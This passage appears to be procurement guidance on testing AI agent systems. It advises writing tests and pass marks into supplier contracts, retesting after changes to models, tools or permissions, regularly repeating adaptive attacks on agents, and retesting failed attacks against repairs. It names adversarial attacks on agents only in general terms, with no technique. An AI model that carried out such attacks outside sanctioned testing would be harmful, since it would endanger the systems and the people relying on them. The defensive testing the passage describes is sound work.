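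The buyer of a new system should put these tests and their pass marks into the contract, along with the right to test the supplier's remote connection. The owner should then repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, tools, permissions or software change, and repeat the adaptive attacks on agents regularly even if nothing has changed. A failed test should stay on the list until testers have tried the same attack against the repair, even if the contractor says the repair is finished.
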